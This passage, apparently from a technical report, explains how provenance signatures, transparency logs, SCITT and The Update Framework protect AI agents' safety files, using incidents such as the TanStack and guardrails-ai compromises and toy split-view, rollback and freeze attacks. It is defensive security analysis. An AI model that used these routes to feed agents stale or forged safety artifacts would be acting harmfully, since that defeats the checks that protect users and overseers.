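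Several reports, including one from the security company StepSecurity, said the packages had valid provenance at SLSA level 3. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which does not require isolation. The shared cache and the exposed token both broke level 3 rules, and a platform that met those rules would have blocked this route. The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the rules it cites do prohibit what happened. If security companies can misjudge the level of a build system, a harness that finds a valid attestation is unlikely to do better. It needs a list of build systems whose isolation someone has examined.

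A provenance record gives the build system, the source and the settings. It does not show that the code that ran was what the developers intended, and no rule applied to the record afterwards can show this. According to SLSA, none of its levels would settle that question. The levels also don't cover the mistake that began the attack, which was a job that gave outsiders' code too much privilege.

The fourth premise fails when the source itself is malicious. In 2024, a back door was found in xz-utils, a widely used set of compression tools. A contributor who had spent years gaining the maintainer's trust had added it and signed the releases. Even a perfectly isolated build would have produced a dangerous program from that source. A newer part of the SLSA standard records whether a change to the source was reviewed and who took part. This record helps if the reviewers are honest and careful.

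Some checks outside the signature could have caught the TanStack attack. Both release jobs that published malicious packages failed, so an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have gone off within minutes. Independent builders could also have compiled the same source and compared the results, though this works only for software that compiles to identical output each time. Few companies can run every check on every component. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier run the checks and publish a signed summary, though companies would then have to trust that verifier too.

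GitHub has since closed part of the route. In June 2026, it stopped less trusted jobs from altering shared caches, according to *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. It also announced that it would block the risky kind of job in public repositories by default from December 2.

### A guardrail package in the same campaign

Infosecurity Magazine listed guardrails-ai among the packages hit later in the campaign. Developers use this Python package to check a language model's inputs and outputs, so it is close in purpose to the safety artifacts an agent loads. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), confirms that an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI at about 6 pm Pacific time on May 11, roughly five and a half hours after the TanStack packages appeared. Researchers spotted it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.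 Google's open source security team ties the release to the same worm in a second OSV entry, *MAL-2026-3607* (2026).

Unlike TanStack's case, this one began when someone stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start automated jobs across the organisation's repositories, according to Gurucul, a security company that relays the maintainers' account. The advisory does not mention whether version 0.10.1 carried valid provenance. The case is therefore evidence that attackers reach safety software as well as other software, but not that this version would have passed a signature check. The maintainers found no sign that user data had left through their own systems. They told anyone who had installed the version to treat the machine as possibly compromised.

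Attackers have abused trusted publishing routes at least twice more. Open Source For You's *GitHub Trusted Publishing Bypassed In Red Hat npm Attack* describes how attackers used a stolen developer account to compromise more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages in June 2026. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, September 2026) reports on another malicious npm package with valid provenance.

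### Names that change hands

The identity in a certificate is usually a name, and names can pass to new owners. npm's *trusted publishing*, generally available since July 2025, lets a developer authorize one job in one repository to publish a package. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains that npm then accepts new versions only from that job. As with Sigstore, the job proves its identity with a short-lived token, so there is no password to steal.

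In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in this arrangement. npm recorded the repository by name and did not check the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository and includes in the token. If the developer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and receive permission to publish the package. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Bloom tested the flaw on its own packages and does not know whether anyone else used it.

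The flaw was narrower than that account suggests. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm relied on the name until the repository published its first version, then tied the permission to the permanent number. Bloom reported the problem on June 6, and on October 2 GitHub announced that an unused permission would expire after 48 hours.

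A version published through the flaw would also have carried valid provenance naming the stranger's repository. Since that repository had taken over the old name, a harness with the old name on its list of expected signers would have wrongly accepted the version, as npm would have. Comparing the permanent number instead of the name avoids this. The security firm's blocklist has the same weakness if the company identifies the firm only by its repository's name.

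AI agents may expose more people to such flaws. Bloom, which sells protection against these flaws, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's claim that it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. The anecdote shows how agents could encounter the flaw, but not that it harmed anyone, since an exposed package is not necessarily malicious.

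Sigstore's signatures also don't record which registry delivered a file. If a publisher uploads a signed package to two registries, both copies have the same signature. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, sees this as a serious gap because of an attack called dependency confusion. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry. If a stranger publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number in a public registry, some installers install the stranger's package instead. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan showed that this worked against Apple, Microsoft and more than 30 other organisations.

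McCann's company is developing his remedy, in which each registry adds its own signature to every package. He writes that existing defences depend on correct settings and fail silently when the settings are wrong. According to SLSA, level 2 provenance already protects against dependency confusion, because the stranger's package cannot carry provenance from the company's own repository. It protects users who check for that repository, but their list of expected repositories is then another setting that has to be correct.

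For the purchasing agent, the missing registry matters less. If the harness requires the security firm's signature, a false server cannot supply a forged blocklist, but it can still supply an old one that the firm signed.

### How many packages have signatures

Kalu and Davis cite several studies that found uneven use of signing, especially in open-source software. More recently, *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* reported that about half of the 27 most-downloaded npm packages don't use the feature, though this is a small sample. Commit, the company that published it, scores packages for security. It dates trusted publishing to 2023, two years before GitHub made it generally available. npm did introduce signed provenance in 2023, so Commit may have counted packages with either feature. For AI models, NVIDIA's catalogue shows that one publisher can sign everything it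 releases, but this is weak evidence about the thousands of smaller publishers on open hubs.

Adoption is slow partly because of policy. InfoQ (2026) notes that GitHub has turned on its milder protections for everyone but left trusted publishing optional. For a decade, npm has also declined requests to let authors sign packages themselves, saying this would discourage contributors.

Sources also disagree about which method is safest. Commit calls trusted publishing the best single defence against stolen credentials. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm*, guidance from a body that supports JavaScript projects, ranks publishing from a maintainer's own computer with a strong second login step as the most secure option today. It recommends this for critical packages with a small, trusted team. The TanStack attack supports its concern that automated pipelines have too many hidden parts.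 But a package built on a laptop cannot reach even SLSA level 2, so users who want provenance would have to give it up for these critical packages.

A signature protects people only if someone checks it, but figures on how often signatures are checked are much harder to find than figures on how often packages are signed. A registry can count the packages that carry signatures, but it cannot count the checks because they happen on users' machines.

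### How long a signature lasts

A signature on a test report may have to remain reliable for years, for instance if a court later investigates an accident. Signature schemes weaken as computers and attack methods improve. An RSA key is safe only while nobody can factor its modulus. In February 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit number from RSA Laboratories' published challenge set. NIST stopped allowing 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013.

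Most RSA keys in use today have 2,048 bits or more. Factoring a 2,048-bit key with the best published method is usually estimated to take about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit key, so factoring mainly threatens old archives that use shorter keys. Sigstore mostly uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on different mathematics that factoring does not affect.

A sufficiently large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves. NIST published two replacement standards in August 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which quantum computers weaken far less. The new signatures are much larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The difference is trivial next to a 100-gigabyte model, but it adds up in a log that stores every signature. OMS lets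 signers choose their key system, which should make it easier to move model signatures to the new standards.

Old signatures can still be useful after their scheme breaks if the security firm signs the files again with a new scheme beforehand. A log entry also helps if outsiders have kept copies of the log, because a forger who breaks a key in 2035 cannot add an entry to a copy saved in 2026. A signature from a long-lived key with no log entry lacks this protection, because its only date is the one the signer wrote into the file, and a forger with the broken key can write any date.

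## Checking that everyone is shown the same file

The third of the seven questions is whether everyone sees the same file, which a signature cannot establish. Suppose the firm that sells the second agent tests it on a hundred customs forms, and the agent fills in 62 correctly. The firm sends an auditor a report that reads "Customs forms 62" and sends the purchasing agent one that reads "Customs forms 91". The toy hash, which adds up letters and counts numbers at face value, gives 243 for the auditor's report and 272 for the purchasing agent's. The firm signs both hashes with its private key, producing the signatures 331 and 497.

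The firm's public key is the pair 3 and 517. The auditor raises 331 to the power of 3, divides by 517 and gets a remainder of 243, so the check passes. The harness does the same with 497 and gets 272, so its check passes too. Each signature shows that the firm signed that report, but not that it signed no others. The auditor and the company would discover the fraud if they compared reports, but they may not know of each other. Engineers call showing different reports to different parties a *split view*, or equivocation.

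A *transparency log* lets them compare what they were shown. It is a public record whose operator can't remove or change an entry without outsiders being able to detect it. If the harness rejects any report that is not in the log, the firm can still lie, but it has to enter "Customs forms 91" publicly, where the auditor can read it.

The company now depends on the log's operator as well. The operator might claim to hold an entry that is missing, alter an old entry, or keep two logs and show them to different people. Short mathematical proofs expose missing and altered entries, but readers can detect a second log only by comparing what they see.

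### A tree of eight entries

Anyone could check a log by downloading all of it, but the largest logs hold more than a billion entries. Logs therefore use a Merkle tree, the same structure that speeds up the hashing of large models, but built from log entries instead of a file's blocks.

To build a tree by hand, we can combine two hashes with a toy rule: triple the left one, add the right one and keep the last three digits. In the log below, entry 3 is the security firm's blocklist, with hash 135, and entry 6 is the report "Customs forms 91", with hash 272. The other entries belong to strangers.

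| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry hashes | 210 | 64 | 135 | 507 | 150 | 272 | 431 | 88 |
| Pairs | 694 | | 912 | | 722 | | 381 | |
| Fours | 994 | | | | 547 | | | |
| Root | 529 | | | | | | | |

The last hash, 529, is the *root*, and it depends on every entry. The operator periodically signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement, "eight entries, root 529", is called a *signed tree head*.

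An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 6, the operator sends the harness three hashes: 150, 381 and 994. The harness already has the report, so it can work its way up to the root:

1. It combines 150 with the report's hash, 272, and gets 722.
2. It combines 722 with 381 and gets 547.
3. It combines 994 with 547 and gets 529, which matches the signed tree head.

If the harness tried this with the auditor's report, whose hash is 243, it would get 442. The proof would fail because that report is not entry 6.

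A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved a tree head when the log had six entries. The root was then 704, the result of combining 994 (entries 1 to 4) with 722 (entries 5 and 6). The log later grows to eight entries, and the operator sends the auditor 994, 722 and 381. The auditor combines 994 with 722 and gets the old root, 704. The auditor then combines 722 with 381 to get 547, and 994 with 547 to get the new root, 529. Since 994 and 722 lead to both roots, the six old entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had replaced the blocklist since the auditor saved the tree head, the hash for entries 1 to 4 would no longer be 994. A dishonest operator could find other numbers that fit this toy rule, but could not do the same with SHA-256.

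Doubling the size of a log adds one hash to an inclusion proof, so a proof for a log of *n* entries contains about log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. One log held 1.25 billion entries in April 2025, and its proofs contained at most 31 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte. Consistency proofs grow at about the same rate.

### Certificate Transparency

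The largest use of these trees is protecting websites. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate that ties a public key to the site's name. Browsers trust hundreds of certificate authorities, and any one of them can issue a certificate for any site.

In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates, including some for Google. Someone used them to spy on internet users in Iran, according to Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog about certificates. The signatures were valid, and the site owners had no way of knowing the certificates existed.

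Certificate Transparency was developed in response. Authorities enter the certificates they issue in public logs, where a site's owner can look for any it didn't order. The first version of the standard dates from June 2013. By 2018, more than 60 per cent of the secure pages that Chrome users loaded came with evidence that their certificates had been entered in at least two logs, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of such systems. The logs also exposed false certificates from Symantec, then one of the large authorities.

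In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) found that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave all enforce logging. Browsers with a published policy generally require evidence from two logs, or three for certificates that last more than 180 days. A newer Chrome policy requires authorities to log every publicly trusted certificate. DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, tells customers who want to stay out of the logs after June 1, 2026, to use private certificates.

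Under the 2013 standard, a log runs a live database that handles queries about single entries. Newer logs instead store the tree as ordinary files called *tiles*, which never change once they are full and which any web server can deliver. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, planned to stop writing to its old logs on November 30, 2025, and to shut them down three months later, according to Aas (2025).

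### What a log receipt promises

Several parties check a log. A *monitor* reads all the entries and looks for any that should not be there. An *auditor* checks the operator's conduct, for instance by asking for consistency proofs. A *witness* does the same and then countersigns the tree head, so that others can rely on the check. One organisation can have more than one of these roles.

Monitors need help from the people the entries are about. A monitor can find every certificate for example.com, but only the site's owner knows which ones it ordered. Solomon, in *Introducing Certificate Transparency Monitoring*, says this is why the web company Cloudflare began emailing site owners about new certificates instead of trying to find the bad ones itself.

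When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed receipt, and the authority usually puts it inside the certificate. With the receipt, the log's operator promises to add the certificate to the tree, typically within 24 hours. The receipt doesn't show that the operator kept this promise, that the site's owner approved the certificate, or that anyone has looked at the certificate.

A dishonest operator could therefore issue a receipt and never add the entry. The browser would accept the certificate, and no monitor would see it. An inclusion proof would expose this, but requesting one reveals to the log's operator which site the user is visiting. Treitz found that, for this reason and for speed, none of the browsers with documented behaviour requests one. Chrome instead sends a random sample of receipts from users who have opted in to a Google service that checks whether the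 entries exist.

Treitz used a program that searches for attacks on a formal model of the system. In the basic design, outsiders can identify a cheating authority only if the log is honest. Chrome's sampling can remove that requirement, but it can't be removed by *gossip*, a rival proposal in which users exchange the tree heads they have seen. One limit of gossip is that everyone's tree heads still agree if a certificate appears in no version of the log.

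An AI agent's safety files can avoid this weakness. The provider can attach an inclusion proof to each file, so the harness does not have to ask the operator for anything. The provider must wait briefly while the log adds the entry.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Millions of devices rely on it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a small Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone who held a matching private key and could intercept a user's traffic might have posed as the service. The attack would have worked only against software that trusted Fina. Windows trusted it by default, but Apple, Android, Chrome and Firefox did not.

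All twelve certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare, which operates both a log and a monitor, did not notice them. A post on the forum Hacker News raised the issue on September 1, 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two direct reports over the next two days, and began to investigate only after someone wrote to a public mailing list on September 3. By then Fina had revoked nine of the certificates, five of them within 33 minutes of issue. It revoked the remaining three on September 4.

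In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that it "failed three times". Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters were too weak for staff to find a suspicious certificate among the many that Cloudflare orders for itself. Because of this noise, it had not turned on alerts for all of its domains.

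Fina blamed a typing error during internal tests and said it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It also called the discovery lucky. Most programs that connect to such a service don't require certificates to be in a log, so an attacker could have fooled them with unlogged certificates. Unmitigated Risk adds that attackers can also read the logs to find authorities that often make mistakes.

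Cloudflare changed its certificate monitoring on August 13, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The service now covers more than 650,000 customer domains. Cloudflare issues many certificates for its customers and renews some of them about six times a year, and each renewal used to trigger an email. One customer stopped reading the alerts and then turned them off everywhere. The emails were going to become more frequent, because the industry has agreed to cut the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by 2029.

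Yang and Nakarikanti explain the repair in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*. Cloudflare creates a new pair of keys for each certificate and now records a hash of the public key before ordering the certificate. When a certificate appears in a log, the monitor hashes its public key and sends no alert if the hash matches one on record.

This should make the remaining alerts worth reading. But it also means that a certificate an intruder ordered through Cloudflare's own system would match and raise no alert. The announcement does not cover certificates for IP addresses, the kind that Cloudflare missed in 2025.

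### When the log itself fails

Logs fail fairly often, mostly by accident. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which put the log permanently out of use. In six of those 16 cases, the log had issued receipts for certificates that it never added to its tree. Five of these six logs issued receipts first, added the entries to the tree later, and lost some in between. Ayer recommends that operators sign and store the new tree head before they return a receipt. Together with simpler storage and protection against wrong settings, this would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the failures.

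On June 30, 2021, Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log and computed a root that did not match the signed one. One bit in the hash of one entry had flipped before the operator signed the tree head, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. Ayer found the bit by flipping each one in turn until the result matched the tree. DigiCert could not repair the log, because it would have needed either a new entry that matched the wrong hash, which SHA-256 makes infeasible, or a second tree head for the same tree size, which would have looked like a split view.

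Website users noticed nothing, because one failed log doesn't invalidate a certificate. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) explains that Chrome and Safari require at least one receipt from a log that is currently in good standing, but the others may come from logs that were in good standing when they issued the receipt. An agent that relied on a single log for its policy files would not have this protection.

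The spare receipts help only if someone checks them. In March 2023, a log called Sabre signed its receipts with a test log's key for 20 hours. Authorities could have rejected these receipts and asked another log. According to SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023), some authorities were likely to copy the receipts into certificates without checking them, and browsers reject receipts signed with the wrong key.

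In March 2025, three DigiCert logs failed together under a surge of new entries. Google had told DigiCert on March 17 about missed deadlines, and Chrome's sampling later found receipts with no matching entries. DigiCert's own systems had also raised alerts, but nobody acted on those for one of the logs, Nessie 2025, until March 31. In *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), the company blames alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear responsibility. A fourth log, Yeti 2025, also failed, and in July *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced its retirement after unrecoverable errors.

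Ayer lists only one failure caused by a security breach. On May 3, 2020, DigiCert announced that intruders might have obtained the signing key of its CT2 log through flaws in Salt, a program for managing servers. DigiCert (2020) did not believe anyone had misused the key, but shut the log down. A thief with that key could have produced receipts for certificates that were not in any log.

Chrome responds to accidents and attacks in nearly the same way. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, its notice about the CT2 log, describes treating log incidents as equivalent to intentional misbehaviour. Outsiders often cannot tell an accident from an attack. Four of Ayer's 23 failures involved tree heads that contradicted each other, as they would in a split view. In one, an operator had reused a live log's key for a test. In another, an operator had connected a test log to live data. A third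 followed a hasty recovery from a 2017 outage at Amazon's storage service. The security company Venafi later confirmed in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017) that it had lost no certificates.

### Catching a split view

*Gyokuro* (2026), a paper on private lookups, gives the example of a dishonest operator who keeps two logs, A and B, with a false certificate only in A. The operator shows A to browsers, which confirm that the certificate is in the log, and B to monitors, which detect nothing wrong. Both logs produce valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Treitz points out that a consistency proof compares a log only with what the same person saw earlier.

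The remedy is to compare tree heads, which are small enough to send anywhere. The toy log has the root 529. If entry 6 were the auditor's report, the root would be 442. If the auditor and the harness's owner exchanged these two roots, each with the operator's signature and the same count of eight entries, they would have proof of misconduct that anyone could check.

In practice, few users compare what they are shown. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a monitor Google runs to check Certificate Transparency logs for availability, missing entries and inconsistent trees. On-call engineers aim to respond within 24 hours. The monitor would catch an operator who showed Google two versions of a log, but it could miss one who always showed Google the same version and showed somebody else another, unless evidence of the other version reached Google another way.

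Witnesses compare tree heads routinely. A witness stores the last tree head it signed, for example "six entries, root 704". When the operator presents "eight entries, root 529", the witness requests a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof holds. The harness accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of signatures the harness should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are *n* witnesses and the harness requires *k* signatures. To keep two versions going, the operator needs *k* signatures on each, and any two groups of *k* witnesses share at least 2*k* − *n* members. Those members would have to sign both versions, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses, one dishonest witness could be enough if the harness requires three signatures, but it takes at least three if the harness requires four. However,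 requiring four means the harness would have to stop accepting new tree heads whenever two witnesses were offline.

Some logs already work this way. Sigsum, an open-source log for signed hashes, lets each user decide which witnesses must have signed.

Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) say in *Fortress* that every existing design depends on outside help, whether a public bulletin board, a blockchain or a gossip network. They propose using people's contact lists instead. In each round, every user signs the tree head they received and sends it through the service to their contacts and their contacts' contacts. The service cannot forge these signatures, so it cannot hide that it gave two users different tree heads.

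The protocol is vulnerable when someone loses a phone and needs a new key, because the service could hand out a false key in that person's name. The user then has to confirm details with one contact outside the service, for instance by scanning a code in person. Others accept the new key only when a majority of the user's contacts have confirmed it. Kucherenko and colleagues prove that either everyone sees the same thing or an honest user obtains public proof of cheating, as long as the service hasn't compromised users who are too close together in the network. Their proof also assumes that every user is online in every round, and they acknowledge that the protocol is not ready for use.

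### Rekor and a general standard

Rekor, the log in which Sigstore records its signatures, is the log most likely to hold an AI safety artifact today, since it can already record signatures for models and Red Hat's agent cards. Sigstore released a second version, Rekor v2, in October 2025. It stores its tree as tiles, like the newer certificate logs, and returns an inclusion proof a few seconds after each upload. Signers are meant to keep this proof with the file. In *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore promised to build in witnesses "soon".

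Sigstore planned to make version 2 the default but has dropped that plan. It says the public service will keep using version 1 by default for the foreseeable future because version 2 requires changes to other people's software, as will the coming move to signatures that resist quantum computers. Projects can still choose version 2, and one from NVIDIA uses it by default, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. Most signers will therefore not yet get the stronger protection against split views that Sigstore promised for version 2.

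An open-source tool called rekor-monitor alerts developers when a new signature appears under their name. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes preparing the tool for everyday use, and warns that being in the log does not make an entry trustworthy. In the TanStack attack, the malicious packages carried genuine Sigstore signatures from the project's own release job. An alert about them would have looked like one for an ordinary release, and a maintainer would have had to realise that nobody had planned a release.

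The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general design for such logs in June 2026, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues treat certificate logs as one case of a wider idea, in which anyone can log a signed statement about anything. Their examples include audit reports and policy definitions, so the design could cover both the seller's test report and the company's policy file.

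A SCITT log checks each statement's signature and applies its own admission rules. It must publish those rules in the same log, so an auditor can repeat the checks using the rules that applied at the time. The log must add the statement before it releases the receipt, and the receipt must be able to carry an inclusion proof. This avoids a problem with certificate logs, which can promise to add an entry later. Several were discontinued after they failed to add entries on time.

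The standard has other gaps. It requires that everyone with access to a log see the same entries, but it lets each operator decide how to ensure this, and access need not be public. It also allows an operator whose signing key has been stolen to roll the log back to a point before the theft. That may be sensible, but a monitor would see entries disappear, which an append-only log is supposed to prevent.

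Birkholz and colleagues say that logging a statement proves only that its issuer made it. They warn that issuers may log some statements and leave out others, and they advise users to refuse any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. If the harness followed this advice, the seller would have to log "Customs forms 91" for the harness to accept it. But nothing would force the seller to log "Customs forms 62", or to disclose that it had run the test ten times and reported the best result.

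A companion standard for the programming interface was nearly finished in August 2026, according to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. Proposals for agents are at a much earlier stage. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for signed records of an agent's messages and tool calls that a SCITT log could accept. It was a first draft, due to expire at the end of August.

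### A log that preserved malware

The programming language Go has had a transparency log for its software since 2019. When a developer installs a *module*, a package of Go code, the Go tools usually download it from a mirror run by Google, which keeps a copy of each version it has fetched. The log is a separate *checksum database*, built as a Merkle tree, that records each version's hash. The tools refuse a download whose hash doesn't match, so every developer who installs the same version gets the same bytes.

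In February 2025, the security company Socket reported a malicious module whose name imitated BoltDB, a popular database. Its author had published it in 2021, and the mirror had stored a copy. The author then changed the GitHub repository so that the same version number pointed to harmless code. Anyone who reviewed the repository saw the harmless code, while the mirror kept delivering the malicious copy for more than three years and the checksum database kept confirming its hash.

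The log worked as designed, since it guarantees that a version never changes and this version did not change. The split view was between the repository that reviewers read and the mirror that developers installed from. A reviewer who compared a hash of the repository's code with the checksum database would have found a mismatch. The purchasing agent therefore gains little from an auditor's approval unless the auditor examined the exact file whose hash is in the log.

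### Who would monitor a log of AI policy files?

The company's security team is the natural monitor for the company's own policy file because, like a website's owner, it alone knows which versions it approved. It would have far fewer entries to read than Cloudflare, since a company might change its policy a few times a month, while authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day. The company might not want to publish its spending limits, but SCITT lets an issuer log a hash in place of the text. The team could still spot a version it had never approved, and outsiders would see that the policy had changed without seeing what the change was.

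For the blocklist, the security firm could watch the log for entries signed in its name. This would reveal a thief who had taken over the firm's account. It would not help if the firm itself gave some customers a different list, because the firm would be unlikely to report itself. Customers would have to check the log themselves and notice two lists for the same day.

Test reports are even harder to monitor. The seller has a reason to cheat, so the monitor has to be an auditor, a buyer or a rival seller. It would need to recognise when two entries describe the same agent and test. SCITT has a subject field that lets a monitor group entries, but the issuer fills it in, so a seller could file "Customs forms 62" under one name and "Customs forms 91" under another. Even if both were under the same name, the higher score could come from an honest retest of an improved agent.

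Someone must also act on what the monitors find. *SoK* observes that for certificates, this power belongs to the few companies that make browsers, because only they can block an authority for everyone. The nearest equivalent for agents is the harness maker, which could refuse files without a receipt. But some harness makers also publish safety artifacts, so they would be enforcing the rule against themselves. Anthropic, for example, makes Claude Code and maintains the blocklist it consults.

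## Checking that a blocklist is current and what is on it

On Tuesday morning, the security firm discovers that a shop called Phantom Outlet takes payments and ships nothing. It adds the shop to its blocklist at noon. An hour later, the purchasing agent is about to order from the shop, but its harness still has Monday's list. Nobody has altered that list, its signature is valid, and all the firm's customers received the same one. The harness finds no problem and lets the order through.

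The fourth of the seven questions is about *freshness*, which means that a file is the latest version and not an old one replayed. According to The Update Framework's *Security*, software that fetches updates can ensure freshness only if it never accepts a file older than one it has already seen and recognises when it may be missing newer files. The second requirement is harder to meet because a harness that receives nothing new can't tell from the files alone whether the firm had nothing to add or somebody is holding back an update.

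Freshness matters most for *revocation*, the withdrawal of trust from a key or file that was once valid. The owner can publish a notice, which takes effect immediately but only for the people it reaches. Alternatively, the owner can put an expiry date on every approval, so that it lapses unless somebody renews it. Expiry works even when no message arrives, but it doesn't withdraw trust before that date. A blocklist is a collection of notices, so it helps a harness only if the harness receives them in time.

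### Versions 41 and 42

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for delivering software updates safely, begun in 2009 after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. Its specification describes three attacks that use old files with valid signatures. In a *rollback attack*, an attacker offers the harness files older than the ones it has. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps offering the files it already has, so it never detects that newer ones exist. In a *mix-and-match attack*, the attacker combines files that never existed together.

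TUF answers these attacks by dividing the signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own file, and every file has a version number and an expiry date. Suppose Monday's blocklist is version 41 and contains only Bogus Bargains, with the toy hash 135. Tuesday's version 42 adds Phantom Outlet, which brings the hash to 315. The firm might then publish these files on Tuesday:

| Role | Content of its signed file | Valid for |
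|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles | 1 year |
| Targets | Version 42: the blocklist has the hash 315 | 90 days |
| Snapshot | Version 42: the current targets file is version 42 | 7 days |
| Timestamp | The snapshot file's version, 42, and its hash | 1 day |

The harness checks the root file first, then the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets file and finally the blocklist. At each step it checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date. Under The Update Framework, the application can't open the blocklist until every check has passed.

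Suppose the harness loads version 42, and an intruder on the firm's server later offers it the complete set of files for version 41. All the signatures are valid, but the harness rejects the files because 41 is lower than 42. This check needs a record of the last version loaded, which TUF requires the harness to save to disk. But some agents run in temporary environments that start clean for each session. If the record is lost between sessions, the harness has nothing to compare version 41 with, and only the expiry dates protect it.

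The freeze attack works on a harness that last updated on Monday. The intruder keeps serving Monday's files, and the version check passes because the version number, 41, has not dropped. But if the firm signed Monday's last timestamp file at 6 pm, it expires at 6 pm on Tuesday, and the harness then detects that something is wrong. By then it has missed Phantom Outlet for six hours. In the worst case, the intruder has a timestamp file from just before noon on Tuesday, and the gap lasts a full day. The longest gap that can go unnoticed is therefore the lifetime of the timestamp file. The firm could cut that lifetime to an hour, but then an hour's breakdown at the firm would leave every customer without a valid list.

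As an example of the mix-and-match attack, suppose a second team at the firm signs a list of exceptions naming the shops it has cleared. Phantom Outlet was on that list until Tuesday. If an intruder combines the new blocklist with Monday's exceptions, the harness blocks the shop and then unblocks it. The snapshot file prevents this by recording which version of each team's file belongs to the current set.

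Regular renewals are worth the effort for a blocklist because a freeze attack, which keeps agents on an old copy, causes the harm that the list is supposed to prevent. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these renewals "heartbeats" and says they are by far the most controversial part of the design, since they address a fairly narrow threat. That view is reasonable for a program with a few releases a year.

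The protection also depends on correct code and an accurate clock. According to Vulners' *GHSA-66X3-6CW3-V5GJ*, go-tuf, an implementation of TUF in the Go programming language, once failed to check properly for rollback in any role except root. An attacker could therefore get a user to install software older than the version the user already knew about. A harness whose clock is a week behind will accept a list that expired six days ago. The TUF specification lists wrong clocks among its open questions.

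### Stolen and replaced keys

The separate roles also limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. The timestamp key signs so often that it has to be on a computer with an internet connection. TUF treats the risk from its theft as minimal, since the key can't approve a new file. This is less reassuring for a blocklist, because a thief with the timestamp key and control of the server could keep renewing Monday's list until Monday's snapshot file expired, up to a week later in this example.

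Having the snapshot file expire sooner would help, but TUF's guidance is to keep the snapshot and targets keys offline. Someone at the firm would then have to take them out of storage for every new version, which is manageable for a program released monthly but a heavy burden for a blocklist that changes every hour.

The root keys are the most valuable, so TUF lets the firm require signatures from several of them. Suppose the firm has five root keys and requires three signatures. If a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each key in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least three that year is about 1 in 100,000. This assumes the keys are kept in different places, because one burglary could take all five from the same safe.

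To revoke a stolen key, the firm issues a new root file without it. Version 4 of the root file needs signatures from enough of the keys listed in version 3 and enough of those listed in version 4. A harness that has been off for a year can therefore download each missing version in order and check it against the one before. An intruder on the server can hold back the new root file, just as they can hold back a new blocklist, and the harness will keep trusting the stolen key until the old root file expires. If a thief steals enough root keys to sign a root file, TUF advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over the affected machines.

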